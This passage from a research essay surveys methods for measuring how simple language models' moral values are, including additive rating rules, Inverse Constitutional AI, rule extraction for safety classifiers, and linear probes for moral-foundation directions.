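Either way, accounting for the premium itself doesn't require many more factors. A full table of the profiles' ratings has 160 numbers. The additive rule needs 22 (20 act ratings, a slope and a constant), or 23 with one extra term. Foundations seem to add little. Profiles with a loyalty act averaged about 10 points above the line and those with a care act about 9 below, while profiles with acts from the other three foundations averaged close to it. Zhang and colleagues did not fit a rule with an extra term, so it is unclear how much of the remaining variance such a term would explain.

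The ten models' profile ratings correlate at 0.939 on average, mostly because the models agree about the single acts. Their residuals also correlate, at 0.565, which would not happen if the residuals were only random errors by each model. A single correction might therefore work for all ten models, but they could also share a long list of exceptions learned from similar text.

Part of the agreement may come from the schedule, because all ten models judged the same pairs of profiles in the same order. An easy run of opponents could inflate a profile's rating in every model. Running ten additive judges through the same schedule would show how large this effect is.

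### How people combine good and bad deeds

The team gave ten of the comparisons to 25 people. In five, one profile had a much higher sum, and people chose the one the models rated higher 91% of the time. The other five tested the premium. All ten models favoured the same profile in each of these, but people agreed with them in only 62% of choices, which is not clearly different from an even split with so few participants. The contrast exaggerates how much more uniform the models are, because each model's preference comes from ratings built on many choices, while each person answered once.

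Older research on people doesn't settle on one rule either. In *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?*, Justin Landy and Alexander Perry describe judgments of character as simple averages of the available information. They found no departure from a straight line even at exceptionally high levels of virtue, and so no sign of a premium. Landy and Adriazola (2026), in *The what, how, and why of moral character judgments*, now propose an average that gives negative information more weight than positive.

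Studies differ on how much the size of a good deed matters. Johnson and Ahn, in *Principles of moral accounting*, found that good acts only partly offset bad ones and that the size of the good act hardly matters. In their example, someone who litters and then picks up the same amount of trash still deserves some blame, and picking up twice as much makes little further difference. Tan, Anderson and Basu, in *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, found that differences in size affect praise more than blame. People saw a bigger moral difference between donating 410 and 520 cans of food than between stealing 410 and 520. The extra weight the models give to extreme virtue resembles this second pattern, although Tan and colleagues compared amounts of the same kind of act and did not mix good deeds with bad.

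### What the design leaves out

The test cannot distinguish adding from averaging because every profile has exactly two acts. The average of two scores is half their sum, so both rules rank the profiles identically. The rankings can differ when the number of acts varies. For example, if an extreme virtue scores 10 and a minor one scores 2, adding the minor virtue to a profile that contains only the extreme one raises the sum from 10 to 12 but lowers the average from 10 to 6. Including some profiles with one or three acts in the same comparisons would distinguish the two rules.

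The profiles also exclude some of the interactions most likely to break an additive rule. Johnson and Ahn found that a good act earns more credit when it makes up for a similar harm, and when it comes after the harm rather than before. In the arena, the two acts always come from different foundations, and their order is random. Most descriptions mention some circumstances, such as the death threats that an honest judge defies, but each act always appears with the same ones. The test therefore can't show whether a model would judge the act differently in another situation, which biases it towards finding simple values.

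All the choices came from a single question that allowed no ties. Another wording might produce a different rule, because earlier work reviewed in *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) shows that prompts, perspective and procedure can all influence a model's moral judgments. Elo also assigns every act one rating even if the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the ratings can suggest a consistent ranking that the model doesn't have. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), four of five models seemed to have consistent and similar rankings when the researchers averaged choices between moral principles over different levels of severity and both orders of presentation. The paper attributes this apparent hierarchy to the averaging.

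Even if a model added perfectly, the 229 act ratings would remain unexplained. At eight bits each, they take 1,832 bits, far more than the rule for combining them. The foundation labels don't shorten the list much, because the average ratings of the five foundations differ by only 47 points, from 972 for sanctity to 1019 for authority. Authority ranks first in eight of the ten models across all the acts, but close to last among the 20 acts in the profiles. As with the utilities of outcomes, a shorter description would have to predict the ratings from attributes of the acts, such as how many people an act helps and how much the person doing it sacrifices.

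## Reproducing judgments from short written rules

If a few sentences such as "saving a life outweighs any petty wrong" could replace the 229 act ratings, the ratings would take far fewer bits to describe. To look for such sentences, researchers show a language model a sample of judgments and ask it to propose rules. An interpreter model, also a language model, then tries to reproduce other judgments by applying those rules. If a handful of rules reproduces the judgments with high fidelity, the values behind them are probably simple, at least for a reader who already understands the words.

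### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, a training method, a model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start from choices between pairs of texts and search for the constitution c that solves

max agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n.

Here p_o stands for the original choices, p_M(c) for the choices that an interpreter M makes when it follows c, and |c| for the number of principles. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match, so on held-out pairs it is the same as fidelity. The search has five steps:

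1. **Propose.** A language model sees a pair of texts and the choice between them, and suggests rules of ten words or fewer that could explain the choice. A second prompt asks for rules that favour bad traits, because one prompt rarely produced both kinds.
2. **Cluster.** A program groups rules with similar meanings.
3. **Sample.** It picks one rule at random from each group.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each rule separately to every pair and reports which text the rule favours, or that it does not apply.
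5. **Filter.** The program drops rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top n.

Findeis and colleagues wanted to find biases in human preference data, but the same steps would work on a model's own judgments. A researcher could give the model 2,000 pairs of actions, ask which action in each pair is morally better, and use its answers in place of the human choices. The interpreter should be a different model, because the model under study would reproduce most of its own answers without any rules.

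### Tests on planted rules and human choices

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial datasets, each with 30 pairs that followed three known principles. The principles in the first dataset were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue and lemon ice cream to raspberry. In the second, they were to prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers, and in the third, those preferences were reversed. The interpreter was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model.

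| Planted preferences | Agreement without rules | Agreement with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cats, green, lemon | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92% |
| The reverse of those | 0% | 84% |

These figures come from the same pairs that the rules were based on, so they show only that the method can recover a simple pattern. They also suggest that the method tends to overestimate the number of rules. For the cat dataset, agreement was 52% with one rule, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. One correct rule, with random guesses for the other pairs, would have matched about 67% of the judgments, and three correct rules would have matched all of them.

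For a harder test, they used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of responses that people had compared. The rules did not help here: GPT-4o matched 68% of held-out choices with them and 73% without. They then reversed every choice to see whether rules could overcome GPT-4o's own preferences. In the larger run, with 324 pairs for finding rules and 324 for testing, GPT-4o matched 61% of the reversed choices with rules and 34% without.

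Newer models have not changed the results much. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search with six models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three sets of human preferences. Lists of 30 rules reproduced 64.5% of held-out choices on average. The team also showed the proposing model examples where a rule had failed and asked it to rewrite the rule. The new versions often contained exceptions, such as preferring concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity", but fidelity rose by only one percentage point.

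People's choices are noisy, and different people may follow different rules, so low fidelity here is weak evidence of how well rules would describe a single model. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the responses in 27,734 pairs, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer. They extracted 32 features on which the responses differed and had GPT-5.1 describe each feature in words. With the method that produced the most readable features, 18 of the 32 descriptions passed a test on new examples. One of these features was whether a response fulfils a sensitive request or refuses it.

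A regression on those 32 features predicted the models' choices poorly, scoring between 0.61 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features from a neural network trained to predict the same choices scored between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of these 32 learned features were readable. The models' choices therefore follow patterns that the readable features miss. Some of these patterns may depend on context, because the trained network also received the user's question, while the readable features captured only the difference between the two responses. For example, a model that chooses detailed legal answers but brief greetings would look inconsistent without the question.

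### "Because" and "despite"

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that include opposing considerations. They studied Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, two language models that classify text as harmful or harmless.

The first algorithm, CLoVE, explains the classifier's verdicts one at a time. A language model lists reasons for calling the text harmful and reasons for calling it harmless. A standard tool called LIME finds the words that most influenced the classifier, and another language model discards any reason that those words do not support. In one example, the classifier wrongly labels as harmful a question about how to cut the heads off fish the user is cooking. CLoVE's explanation is that the classifier did so because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary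 context" and "genuine inquiry".

The second algorithm, GloVE, condenses many such explanations into one set of rules. It groups similar reasons, has a language model suggest general labels for each group, and keeps the label that follows from the most reasons. After several rounds of merging, it writes rules of the form "harmful if A, despite B or C". A rule applies only when the text contains A and at least one of the opposing reasons. A text could therefore trigger both "harmful if violence, despite cooking" and "harmless if cooking, despite violence", and the rules alone would not determine whether it is harmful.

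| Dataset | Fidelity to Granite Guardian | Fidelity to Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI moderation data | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Gajcin and colleagues call their rule sets concise, but in their main results they do not report how many rules produced each fidelity score. A fidelity of 0.98 with five rules would suggest that the judgments are much simpler to describe than the same fidelity with five hundred.

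The highest scores probably reflect one-sided datasets. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so a working classifier will call nearly all of them harmful, and the rule "everything is harmful" will match it. One of the team's checks supports this explanation. When they removed the step that verifies labels, the rules matched Granite Guardian on 0% of SimpleSafetyTests. Such complete disagreement is very unlikely unless the classifier gives almost every request the same label and the rules always give the opposite one.

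The published scores also give a lower bound on how well a constant answer would do on some of the harder datasets. Without the verification step, the rules for Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation data had a fidelity of 73% but an F1 score of zero, so they never correctly identified a harmful text. All of their matches must have been texts that Llama Guard also called harmless, so the rule "nothing is harmful" would have scored at least 73%. The full method scored 57%. A similar calculation gives a constant answer at least about 61% on XSTest and 70% on BeaverTails, where the full method scored 60% and 73%. On these three datasets, GloVE's full method therefore beat a constant answer by at most about three percentage points.

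The result for Granite Guardian on OpenAI's moderation data is more impressive. The published scores imply that always giving the same answer would score at most about 68%. GloVE reached 83%, although a second run reached only 74%. Short rules reproduced Granite Guardian's judgments well but Llama Guard's badly on the same texts, so the dataset is not the only source of difficulty. Llama Guard's decision boundary may fall somewhere that the proposing model did not describe.

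XSTest includes safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A crude rule that flags violent words works on most collections of harmful requests but fails on these, because the wording is violent and the intent is harmless. Adding such cases to a test is more informative about the complexity of the judgments than adding many obvious ones.

### A curve instead of a score

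A better measurement would show how fidelity grows with the number of rules. The researcher would find the best list of one rule, then of two, five, ten and so on, and test every list on the same held-out judgments with the same interpreter. If F(n) is the fidelity of the best list with at most n rules, the useful quantity is

(F(n) − F(0)) / (F_max − F(0)).

F(0) is the fidelity of the interpreter without rules, or of always giving the same answer if that is higher. F_max is the highest fidelity any rules could reach, given that the model sometimes answers the same question differently. If F(0) is 70%, F_max is 90% and five rules reach 82%, those rules achieve 60% of the possible improvement over F(0).

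Asking each question several times gives an estimate of F_max. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time on every question will give the same answer twice in only 82% of repeated pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), but a perfect set of rules would match 90% of its answers. Using 82% as F_max would make the rules look better than they are.

Testing on held-out cases is essential because a search through many candidate rules will find some that fit by luck. When Clifford and colleagues took a majority vote across the 30 rules in each list, the result matched 69.5% of the choices used to select the rules but only 60.7% of new ones.

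They also plotted fidelity against the number of rules and found little improvement beyond 20 to 30. On one dataset, fidelity fell as the list grew, because weaker rules outvoted better ones. The best achievable fidelity cannot fall as the maximum number of rules rises, since a list of at most 40 rules can always leave out the last ten. A dip is therefore caused by the search or by the way the rules combine, and the researcher should keep the best shorter list. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a suitable search, which adds one weighted objective at a time and looks for candidates in the cases that the current list explains worst. The user chooses how many objectives to find, so the final number is not a measurement of complexity unless somebody tracks how fidelity changes as objectives are added.

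The number of rules is a crude measure of length. "Give the most complete answer, unless the detail obscures accuracy" counts as one rule but contains two considerations and a way to settle conflicts between them. Counting words would be fairer, and converting the rules and their errors into bits would be fairer still. Rules can also be numerical, like the sum of act ratings that Zhang and colleagues tested.

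Specifying how to combine the rules also adds to the description's length. In Clifford and colleagues' tests, an interpreter that read the whole list of 30 rules agreed with a simple majority vote of those rules on only 73% of choices, or 78% with the rewritten rules. The list left out the priorities and trade-offs, and the interpreter supplied its own. Even the length of "go with the majority" depends on the description language. It takes four words in English, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree, which asks about one rule at a time, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to compute a majority of d rules, or 32,768 for 31 rules.

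### What the interpreter already knows

The rule "Prefer the kinder answer" can be four words long because the interpreter has already learned what kindness is from an enormous amount of text. If a list containing this rule achieves 90% fidelity, most of the information may be in the interpreter rather than the list. Several controls can show how much the interpreter contributes.

The simplest control is to run the interpreter without any rules. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o reached 68% with a short constitution and 73% without one, so its own preferences were enough to reach the score it got with rules. This problem would be worse in a study of a chatbot's values if the interpreter came from the chatbot's developer or had learned from similar data.

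Reversing the labels prevents the interpreter from scoring well by following its own preferences, but it could still score well by inverting them. An interpreter that matches 34% of reversed choices could match 66% by always choosing the response it likes less. A single instruction to do so would have beaten the generated constitutions, which reached 61%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, and that a few contrary rules can put the interpreter into an "opposite persona" even for pairs that the rules do not cover. The preferences for cats and lemon ice cream are a better control, because reversing GPT-3.5 Turbo's own choices would have matched only 62% of them. The rules reached 87%, so they must have conveyed something more specific than a reversal.

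Another control is to give the same rules to a different interpreter. In the smaller AlpacaEval test, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices using its own rules, but GPT-3.5 Turbo matched only 39% with the same rules. Findeis and colleagues gave one of the best constitutions to two Claude 3 models, which matched 59% and 60%, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. A weaker model may score lower because it doesn't understand the rules, or because it understands them but fails to set aside its own preferences. Testing it on rules about matters where it has no preference would help to distinguish these explanations.

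Clifford and colleagues measured the disagreement rule by rule. When two models both thought that a rule applied, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time. A single model asked twice agreed with itself 81% of the time, so part of a rule's meaning comes from the model reading it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that the verdicts models reach with a full set of rules are also inconsistent with those they reach by applying the same rules one by one.

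People can also serve as interpreters. Gajcin et al. gave 18 colleagues rules describing a classifier's behaviour and asked them to predict its verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. Those who read GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who read rules about individual words, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rules that work for a language model may be of little use to a person, so a policy's high fidelity does not guarantee that people can understand it.

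Finally, the researcher can rewrite the rules in concrete terms. "Kinder" might become "contains no insult", "offers practical help" and "acknowledges the other person's loss". If it takes twenty such rules to match the fidelity of the original one, the word "kinder" was standing in for about twenty rules. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, show that concrete features can capture a good deal of context. They asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about the actions in 300 scenarios, such as a farmer shooting a stranger near his barn. A language model then extracted yes-or-no features, such as whether there was an armed attacker and whether it was late at night. A formula based on these features matched the majority's judgment in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for language models asked directly. The same approach would work with a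 chatbot's judgments.

Even "armed attacker" requires a reader who can recognize one. Rules that a computer program can check without a language model avoid this requirement but are somewhat less accurate. The method that Gajcin and colleagues used for comparison comes close to this, because it builds a decision tree from the presence of particular words. On SafeRLHF, it matched Granite Guardian 56% of the time, while GloVE's rules about concepts matched it 84% of the time. Part of that gap comes from having a reader who knows what the concepts mean, but the two methods also search for rules differently.

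Relying on the interpreter's knowledge can be reasonable. If the model under study also has a concept of kindness, the short rule "prefer the kinder answer" may accurately reflect how simple the model's values are relative to its own concepts, which is the sense of simplicity Ngo meant. But when comparing two models, the researcher has to use the same interpreter for both and check that it doesn't resemble one more than the other.

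### Rare exceptions

A short rule can have high average fidelity to a model while missing most of what makes the model's values rich. Suppose a model approves whatever causes the least harm, but with fifty exceptions for matters such as promises to the dead. If each exception comes up once in 2,500 ordinary cases, together they affect 2% of cases, so the harm rule alone has 98% fidelity. A test with 1,000 ordinary cases would include only about a third of the exceptions, mostly once each, and a researcher might well attribute the few mismatches to noise.

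Inverse Constitutional AI would not find these exceptions even with far more data, because its default filter drops any rule that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs. Clifford and colleagues lowered the threshold to between 2% and 4%, which is still at least fifty times too high for an exception that comes up once in 2,500 cases. The filter is a poor choice for measuring complexity, though it makes sense for summarizing a dataset, since a rule that applies to three pairs may have fitted them by luck.

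The researcher therefore needs a second curve for unusual cases, such as those where two rules conflict. Another language model could read the rules and write situations in which a sensible person might depart from them. If ten rules reproduce 98% of the original model's judgments on ordinary cases but only 60% on unusual ones, its values are probably more complex than the first curve suggests. Before concluding this, the researcher should reword the unusual cases and ask the model again, to check that its answers aren't just inconsistent.

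### When the search fails

A short list of rules that reproduces the judgments with high fidelity shows that a short description exists, but a failed search doesn't rule one out, because the right rule may be one that nobody proposed. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) found that the original method often wrote rules that fit a single pair too closely, and that these weak rules displaced better ones in later steps. A researcher who relied only on that method's results would have overestimated how complex the preferences were.

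Finding one good list also does not show which considerations produced the judgments. Clifford and colleagues compared lists produced by DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o mini on a dataset of conversations about social and ethical topics. The lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices, respectively, but the first emphasized relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while the second emphasized inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice. This difference matters less for measuring complexity than for explaining the judgments, because two different lists of the same length and fidelity support the same estimate of complexity.

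Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, offer a way to estimate how much a search has missed. They studied human preferences in fields such as mathematics, journalism and fiction, using language models to propose criteria in successive rounds. Their estimate borrows from ecology, where researchers judge how many animals they have yet to see from how often they catch new ones. If G is the accuracy gained in the last round and μ is the chance that the next proposal will be new, the criteria still missing should add at most

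G · μ / (1 − μ),

plus an allowance for rare but valuable ones. For example, if the last round added one percentage point and 20% of its proposals were new, the missing criteria should add no more than a quarter of a point before the allowance.

By this method, Spangher and colleagues estimate that written criteria capture at least 85% of the predictable preference in mathematics, code, law and journalism, but as little as 61% in some other creative fields. A model trained on the texts themselves could predict the rest, but no list of criteria accounted for it. A similar gap for a chatbot's moral judgments would be good evidence that no short list fully captures its values. It would not be proof, because the formula assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first, and it counts only criteria that the proposing model would eventually put into words.

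## Probing whether moral concerns share a direction

A list of rules that mentions both kindness and loyalty may reproduce a network's judgments without showing whether the network represents the two separately. Researchers can test this with linear probes if they have a list of concerns to look for. Many take their list from Moral Foundations Theory, which also supplied the moral labels in the Moral Composition Arena. The theory treats care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty as distinct concerns. A rival theory in psychology reduces all of these to perceived harm. If a network worked that way, probes for these concerns should all yield much the same direction.

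### One direction per foundation

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for these directions in three small OLMo models trained only to predict text, with no further training as assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each of the six foundations. One sentence in each pair had moral content, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic.

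For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson ran 32 of the pairs through a model, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a probe to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones. The smallest model has 2,048 activations per layer, so each of its probes has 2,048 weights. A probe's weights, scaled to form a vector of length 1, are the foundation's direction at that layer. The probes were almost always right on the remaining pairs.

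Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions line up. For directions u and v of length 1, it is

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …,

which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a network had only two activations, with care along (1, 0) and fairness along (0.6, 0.8). The cosine would be 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. A text that moved the activations one unit along the care direction would also move them 0.6 units along the fairness direction, so the fairness probe would partly respond to care. If fairness lay along (0, 1) instead, the cosine would be 0 and a change in one would not affect the other. With 2,048 activations, there is room for a great many directions at nearly right angles, and two random ones usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

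### How neutral texts can create sharing

The six foundations had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 at a middle layer of the smallest model. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the method with six non-moral concepts (sentiment, style, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) to find out whether the method itself produces such similarity.

| Directions compared | Average cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
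| Six non-moral concepts, matched neutral texts | 0.013 | 89° |
| Six moral foundations, matched neutral texts | 0.26 | 75° |
| Six non-moral concepts, one shared set of neutral texts | 0.53 | 58° |

The non-moral probes with matched texts also reached perfect accuracy, so their directions were informative even though they were almost unrelated. But when every non-moral probe used the same 40 neutral statements, their directions looked twice as similar as those of the moral probes.

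A triangle shows why. Suppose that past-tense texts, formal texts and the shared neutral texts produce average activations at the three corners of an equilateral triangle, so that no two groups are more alike than any other two. The tense direction runs from the neutral corner to the past-tense corner, and the formality direction runs from the same neutral corner to the formal one. The angle between them is 60 degrees and the cosine is 0.5, even though tense and formality have nothing in common. Both directions simply lead away from the same neutral texts. (A trained probe does not just subtract averages, but a shared set of neutral texts affects it in much the same way.)

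A researcher who compared care, fairness and loyalty with the same set of neutral sentences could therefore find a "common moral direction" that came in large part from those sentences. Matched twins avoid this because each direction has its own baseline. The problem also affects one of Reblitz-Richardson's checks, which used 30 published vignettes and a single neutral baseline. The check gave an average cosine of 0.62 at one layer of a larger model, which is weak evidence that the foundations share more than the main experiment showed.

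The comparison with 0.013 also has a weakness, because there is no reason to expect tense and topic to be related, whereas care and fairness are both branches of morality. A fairer control would use six branches of one non-moral subject, such as six sports, each with matched neutral texts. If football and tennis also had a cosine of 0.26, the moral result would show only that a network represents a text's broad subject as well as its details. The existing control does show that the method doesn't create the similarity by itself.

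### What partial sharing implies

If every pair of foundations has a cosine of c, each direction can be written as

f = √c · s + √(1 − c) · o,

where s is a direction common to all of them and o is specific to that foundation. With c at 0.26, the common part accounts for 26% of each direction's squared length and the specific part for 74%. A network like this has some general marker of moral content, plus a good deal of information about which kind it is. A single "morality" probe would pick up something of all six foundations but miss most of what distinguishes them.

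The 26% is imprecise. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled sentences, the new directions typically had a cosine of about 0.8 with the originals, and errors of this kind make directions look less alike than they are. If each estimated direction also had a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, and the errors were unrelated, the true average would be about 0.4 (0.26 / 0.8²). The estimate also depends on the method. At the first layer, subtracting average activations instead of training probes raised the average cosine from 0.22 to 0.41.

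Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions span five dimensions at every layer. This shows that they have not merged into one, but the five dimensions are not a count of moral concerns. The calculation subtracts the average direction first, which leaves at most five dimensions, and six random directions would also span all five.

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into communities, will form another. This grouping did not appear at any layer. Of the ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth. With only ten splits, even a first-place ranking would happen by chance one time in ten, so the test could not have strongly supported the theory or ruled out a small effect.

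Care and sanctity were instead paired most often, falling into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both are about protecting something vulnerable. But the paper lists every cosine for three layers, and at all three, care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair. They may cluster together mainly because each differs from liberty, loyalty and authority, which are more similar to one another.

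The directions for different moral concerns became more alike early in training, then slowly separated. Their average cosine rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. This doesn't clearly fit either Ngo's prediction that values become systematized or the prediction that they accumulate special cases. Those predictions are about a network's values, though, and these probes detect only what a text is about.

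### Morality, emotion or evaluation in general

Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are usually more upsetting than their neutral twins, so the shared part of the six moral directions might track emotional tone. Including sentiment among the non-moral concepts does not rule this out, because it was only one of those six concepts. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a better control, which would find directions for several kinds of emotional but non-moral text, again with matched twins. For example, a sentence about a landslide burying a house is distressing even though nobody has done wrong. Nobody has yet run this control on these models. If the emotional directions were as similar to one another as the moral ones are, and pointed the same way as the moral ones, the shared part would probably be emotional.

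Emotional tone can affect a model's moral verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports tests that added an emotion, such as pride or fear, to a situation while leaving the action unchanged. Positive emotions made seven models judge the action more acceptable and negative ones less so, reversing up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments. Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since fear can be a sign that somebody is being harmed.

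The shared part could also represent goodness in general, not just moral goodness. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that many models conflate moral value with grammatical and economic value. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 and a sentence about funding clean water 9.29. Reversing the activations along a moral direction made the models' ratings of grammar and price more accurate, so moral content had been interfering with those ratings. In a supplementary analysis, emotional tone did not explain the overlap between moral and economic value.

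In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested the general explanation more directly in 14 models. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differ morally and others in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. They then searched the attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier words to later ones, for any whose output changes the model's verdict when copied from one phrase to the other.

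When the prompt contained the word "morally", the ten heads identified in each model carried the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for other judgments of conduct. Without that word, they carried about 90% as much. Removing these heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter in both cases. The heads also responded when something good or bad simply happened to a person. In all 14 models, adding one direction to the activations shifted moral and non-moral verdicts alike.

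This is good evidence that models use much of the same machinery for every kind of verdict. But it does not identify what Reblitz-Richardson's directions share, because those directions separate moral sentences from neutral ones, while Liga and colleagues studied the difference between good and bad verdicts.

### Tracing foundations in larger models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 larger networks from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, and the other seven were the same models after training to follow instructions. For each of five foundations (all but liberty), they collected about 200 one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. They then subtracted the average activations on scenes that break only a social convention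 from the average activations on the foundation's scenes. This gave a direction for what distinguishes the foundation from mere oddity or bad manners.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. At the best layer, all five directions separated the relevant posts from the comparison posts in every base model, but only modestly. For the typical base model, a random post about authority scored above a random comparison post 61% of the time, and a random post about loyalty 56% of the time, where 50% is chance. These figures are not directly comparable with Reblitz-Richardson's near-perfect accuracies, because real posts are messier than matched sentences. But they make Yu and colleagues' description of the foundations as highly separable seem too strong.

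To look for smaller components, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that express activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In two 32-layer Llama models, the features that best matched the moral foundations were around layers 15 to 19. In Qwen2.5-7B, they were near the beginning and end of the network, so a layer chosen for one model may not work for another.

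GPT-5.1 described each feature based on the texts that activated it most, and people checked the descriptions. In one Llama model, separate care features responded to graphic suffering and to large tragedies. Other features were less clearly moral. One "authority" feature responded to confident, expert-sounding advice, including advice about clutter, and another responded to job titles containing the word "assistant". The team selected the ten best-matching features for each foundation at each layer they examined, so the number ten does not measure how many components a foundation has.

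They then steered each model along its foundation directions and asked it to complete a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Steering at these strengths lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. The effects varied. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the authority score moved less than a fifth as much as the care score at the same steering strength. Steering with the ten selected features usually had a larger effect than steering along the whole direction.

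These results are stronger causal evidence than Reblitz-Richardson's, which come from preliminary steering tests without random directions for comparison. But Yu and colleagues chose the layer where steering worked best, and they report scores only for the foundation they were steering. Steering along the care direction could also have raised a model's loyalty score, and the reported scores would not show it. The results therefore show that the directions affect answers, but not that the foundations can be adjusted separately.

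### Where the two studies agree

Neither study found the predicted grouping. Yu and colleagues found that sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of 14 models, and that fairness was closer to authority than to care, also in 12. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14. Reblitz-Richardson lists cosines for three layers, and loyalty and authority were the most similar pair at two of them, but their cosine there was only 0.33 to 0.42 and they remained clearly distinct.

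The studies differ more in emphasis. Yu and colleagues argue that the moral foundations are irreducible, which supports the view that morality has many parts, while Reblitz-Richardson stresses that they are both separate and connected. The methods explain some of this difference. Yu and colleagues used subtraction to compare foundations with each other and with social conventions, which removed whatever the two sides of each comparison had in common. Their method is well suited to finding differences between concerns, but not to measuring how much they share.

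They also measured the scenes' sentiment with a program that scores words as positive or negative. Loyalty scenes averaged +0.21, authority scenes −0.19 and conventional scenes +0.01, so negative wording cannot explain all five directions. Emotional tone is still a possible explanation, because a scene of betrayal can be upsetting even when its words, such as "team" and "friend", are pleasant.

Both methods are feasible for a large language model whose activations are available. Reblitz-Richardson ran every experiment on one laptop, while Yu and colleagues needed several powerful processors for the largest models. Outsiders cannot use either method on a closed model. Neither method can find a moral concern that researchers did not list beforehand.

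### Knowing about loyalty without valuing it

A network that predicts text needs to understand loyalty in order to continue a story about a betrayal, whether or not loyalty affects its own choices. Suppose a network's verdict on a case x depends on a score

V(x) = w₁d₁(x) + w₂d₂(x) + … + w₆d₆(x),

where each d is the amount of one foundation present in the case and each w is the weight the network gives it. Probes estimate the d's, but the network's values are in the w's. If the weight on loyalty is zero, a probe can still detect loyalty perfectly. A network might represent six foundations along six unrelated directions and base every verdict on care alone. Its moral concepts would be rich and its values very simple. The same uncertainty affected the maze network's cheese channels, which might have encoded a belief about the cheese rather than a motive to reach it.

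Reblitz-Richardson tested a network on dilemmas in which two moral foundations conflict, as when a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The two foundations contributed about equally to the direction that distinguishes such dilemmas from neutral texts. This suggests that the network represents both sides of the conflict, but it doesn't show which side would win. Together, the two foundations accounted for only about 12% of the dilemma direction, and much of the rest may reflect the style of the stories.

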